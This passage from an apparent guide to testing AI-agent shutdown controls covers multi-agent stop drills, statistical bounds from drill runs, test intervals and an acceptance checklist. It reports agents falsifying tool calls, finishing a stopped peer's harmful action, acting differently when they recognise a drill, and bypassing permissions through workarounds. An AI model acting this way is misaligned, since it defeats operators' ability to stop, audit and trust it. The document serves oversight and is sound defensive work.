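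The drill has to include agents working together. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a test of one agent alone could not have shown what hundreds could do with a shared message board. Even a pair of agents can cause similar problems. Suppose the maintenance agent hands its customer emails to a second agent. If the operator stops only the maintenance agent, the second may go on announcing cancellations that she is trying to reverse. It may also finish the harmful action the first agent started, as models often did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The company should test stopping one agent while the other is running, stopping both together, and stopping them in the middle of a handover.

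The buyer should confirm that an agent has stopped by checking records that no agent can write to. An agent's statement that it has stopped is only more model output, and METR found falsified tool calls in transcripts from OpenAI's test agents. Eurasia Review recommends records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register the effects. Buyers can usually get these records because they own those systems. TechRadar notes that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, but the buyer still has the logs of its own databases and identity service.

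An empty log after a shutdown test can mean either that the agent stopped or that logging stopped. The tester can check by making a harmless change after the stop and seeing whether the log records it. If it doesn't, the tester can't tell from the drill whether the agent stopped. Eurasia Review's rule would then be to treat control as unverified and reduce the agent's permissions until there is better evidence. That is sensible for an agent that can delete bookings, but it would be excessive for one that only drafts replies.

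Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate breaches that come to light late. TechRadar reports that many companies keep logs for 90 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. In the Google case, a victim with 90-day logs could have lost the evidence before it knew to look.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, also recommends rehearsing detection, response and recovery. It advises building ways to terminate agents quickly and having people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker's hidden instruction caused. Buyers should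 still include such actions in their drills, because they have to stop the agent whatever caused its behaviour. Tsipursky adds a test in which a document that the agent must summarise contains a false company policy.

Eurasia Review also recommends drills in which the agent can finish its task only by exceeding its permissions. An agent that finishes the task through an unauthorised workaround fails the drill. Kaynar and colleagues' measure of recovery would have counted some of these workarounds as successes.

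### What a run of successful drills can prove

A series of successful shutdown drills can put a statistical upper limit on the chance that an agent will disobey an order to stop, but no number of drills can rule out failure. Drills therefore cannot meet the standard set by Homeland Security Newswire, which says organisations should withhold access until they are "sure" that an agent will obey.

Suppose each stop fails with chance p, and the drills are independent. The chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, 60 drills would all succeed only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time, so 60 successes are fairly strong evidence that p is lower. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which an unbroken run of successes would have exactly a 5% chance:

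upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance that a stop fails |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is not an estimate of p. A stop that fails once in 50 orders has a 30% chance of passing all 60 drills, the same result as a stop that never fails.

If one of the 60 drills fails, the bound rises to 7.7%. If the team then repairs the cause, the 59 successes will have come from the system before the repair. Restarting the count is safer than keeping them, at least for drills that the repair could affect.

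An automated drill that takes five minutes can run 300 times in 25 hours, so a small company could establish a 1% bound on the chance of failure. A much lower bound isn't practical. The fault tree gave a 0.0011 chance that the stop with a separate console login would fail, and supporting that figure directly would take about 2,700 drills without a failure. The company could instead test each route 300 times and multiply the two bounds, but that assumes the routes fail independently, which separate tests can't show.

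Automated drills leave out the operator. Testing her response takes longer, and some drills should happen at night and without notice, because an operator who expects a stop order will already have the console open.

### Repeated drills under the same conditions

The formula assumes independent drills, and repeating one drill many times doesn't provide them. Suppose the stop always fails while the nightly backup is running, which takes 72 minutes, or 5% of the day. The company could run 300 drills in the afternoon without a failure and claim a 1% bound, but that bound would apply only to afternoons. If stop orders come at random times, one in 20 will fail.

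If the company runs 60 drills in six sessions of ten, and whatever decides the outcome stays the same throughout each session, it has in effect run six drills. That raises the upper bound from 5% to 39%.

The team should therefore vary the time of day, task, load, number of agents, operator and fault, preferably by drawing them at random. The bound then applies to the mixture of conditions as a whole. Sixty successes spread evenly over six faults support a 5% bound for that mixture, but only ten of the drills test any one fault, so the bound for that fault is 26%.

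Random variation can't account for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a drill. Such behaviour is plausible, because OpenAI's test agents reasoned at length about how a test would score them. Good behaviour in drills is therefore weak evidence that a stop works if it relies on the model's cooperation. To test the other stops, the company can give a human tester the agent's tools and credentials and ask the tester to keep the job running after the order to stop. If the tester succeeds, an agent might too.

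### How often to test for hidden faults

A successful drill shows that the stop worked that day. The watchdog could fail the next morning, and the failure might go unnoticed until the next test.

Suppose a safeguard fails at a constant rate λ and the company tests it at intervals of τ. The chance that it fails during one interval is about λτ. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the safeguard is out of action for half of it. The share of time when the safeguard doesn't work, its *average unavailability*, is therefore about

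λτ × ½ = λτ/2.

If a safeguard has a failure rate of λ = 0.02 a month, or about one failure in four years, and is tested monthly (τ = 1), the approximation λτ/2 gives an average probability of 0.01 that it won't work when needed. This approximation is too high when λτ is large, because a safeguard that has already failed can't fail again. The exact formula is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

| Test interval | λτ/2 | Exact |
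|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 month | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| 12 months | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With yearly tests, the watchdog would be unavailable about one in nine times it was needed. Monthly tests would reduce that to one in 100.

Both formulas assume that the test finds every fault and that repair is immediate. A monthly check that the watchdog program is running wouldn't reveal that it had lost permission to kill the harness. If the monthly check finds 90% of faults and only a yearly drill finds the rest, the unavailability is

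0.9 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 12/2 = 0.009 + 0.012 = 0.021.

The monthly check misses one fault in ten, and that one contributes more than the nine it finds. The company's lease has the same limitation. It exposes a dead watchdog, but not one that still sends its signal but can no longer stop anything. Only a drill in which the watchdog has to halt the harness would find that fault.

The failure rate will usually be a guess. If a single watchdog has run for a year without failing, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/12 = 0.25 a month, more than ten times the figure used here. The formula is still useful for choosing a test interval, because halving the interval roughly halves the unavailability at any rate low enough that failures are rare.

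Some drills should use the live system, because a test copy won't have all of the live system's connections. These drills need a harmless task, a time when few people are using the system, and a tested way to release the stop.

### Changes that require a new analysis

Drills are evidence about the system as it was on the day. Some changes make part of that evidence out of date immediately.

| Change | What to analyse or test again |
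|---|---|
| New model or model version | Time budget, monitor settings and all drills in which the agent's speed or behaviour matters |
| New tool | FMEA rows for the tool, unsafe commands it allows and jobs it can leave in a queue |
| New credential or wider permission | Parts of the fault tree that the agent can now reach, and the test of remaining access |
| New approval rule | Replay of the rule over old logs, and the operator's time to decide |
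| New sub-agent or delegation | Drills with agents working together |
| Much more data or work | Row limits, restore time and queue lengths |

People at the company may not notice the last change, because nobody decides to make it. For example, the booking table grew past the query tool's row limit.

A new model calls for the most work, because it may fail in ways the old tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The travel company can rerun its automated drills in a day or so, but it also has to work out which rows to add to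 the FMEA.

Organisations should also revisit the analysis after an incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies advise organisations to check before a restart that monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and to replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. For the booking accident, the tester would give the agent the same 500-row list. A fix that only catches lists of exactly 500 rows would pass that replay, so the tester should also try other lengths.

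### Indicators to watch between drills

Gradual change has no date that could trigger a review. Carlucci and colleagues propose regular operational figures to show whether safeguards are drifting:

- the share of the agent's activity that the monitor covers
- the delay from an alert to an intervention
- the volume of the agent's changes compared with what reviewers can handle
- the quality of reviews, judged from a sample
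- the number and age of exceptions to permission and sandbox rules

The age of an exception matters because most exceptions are supposed to be temporary. If the company has 12 exceptions, all less than a week old, staff are probably handling unusual jobs. If half are over six months old, those six have become the real policy and belong in the fault tree.

The alert-to-intervention delay starts at the alert, so it can be short even if the monitor took 30 minutes to raise one. The company should also record the time from the harmful action to the alert, which it can measure in drills because the tester knows when the fault began. If review volume exceeds what staff can read properly, the extra changes either go through with little scrutiny or pile up in a queue.

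Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing only aggregated or redacted figures and giving an auditor the full data in confidence, because details of gaps in monitoring would help an attacker. They haven't tested whether these indicators predict accidents. A company should therefore record the indicators when it accepts the agent and investigate any marked change, but it shouldn't assume that steady figures mean the agent is safe.

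### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer should ask for dated records and watch at least one drill, choosing its fault and time, because a written plan doesn't show that anyone can carry it out. SANS, a security training provider, asks how long an organisation would take to replace every credential and when it last actually did so. If the evidence for an item is missing, the reviewer should treat the item as unmet and withhold the permissions that depend on it.

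| Item | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The company knows what the agent can reach | A list of tools, credentials, sub-agents and queues, checked against the running system |
| No known single fault defeats the stop | A fault tree with no one-member cut sets, and a drill for each shared part |
| The stop works while a fault is active | Results of varied drills, with the slowest time and every failure |
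| Agents stop as a group | A drill with all agents running and a delegated job in progress |
| Access ends | Refused logins for every credential, in the receiving systems' own logs |
| People can undo the damage | A timed restore, compared with a reference copy, and a list of effects nobody can reverse |
| The agent can't alter the evidence | A failed attempt to change or delete logs with the agent's credentials |
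| Hidden faults don't last | Test dates for the watchdog, lease and backups, with the reasoning behind each interval |
| Somebody can order a stop at any hour | A named person and the result of an unannounced night drill |
| The business can manage without the agent | A record of staff doing its essential work by hand |
| The analysis is current | The date of the last review beside a log of changes to models, tools, credentials and approval rules |
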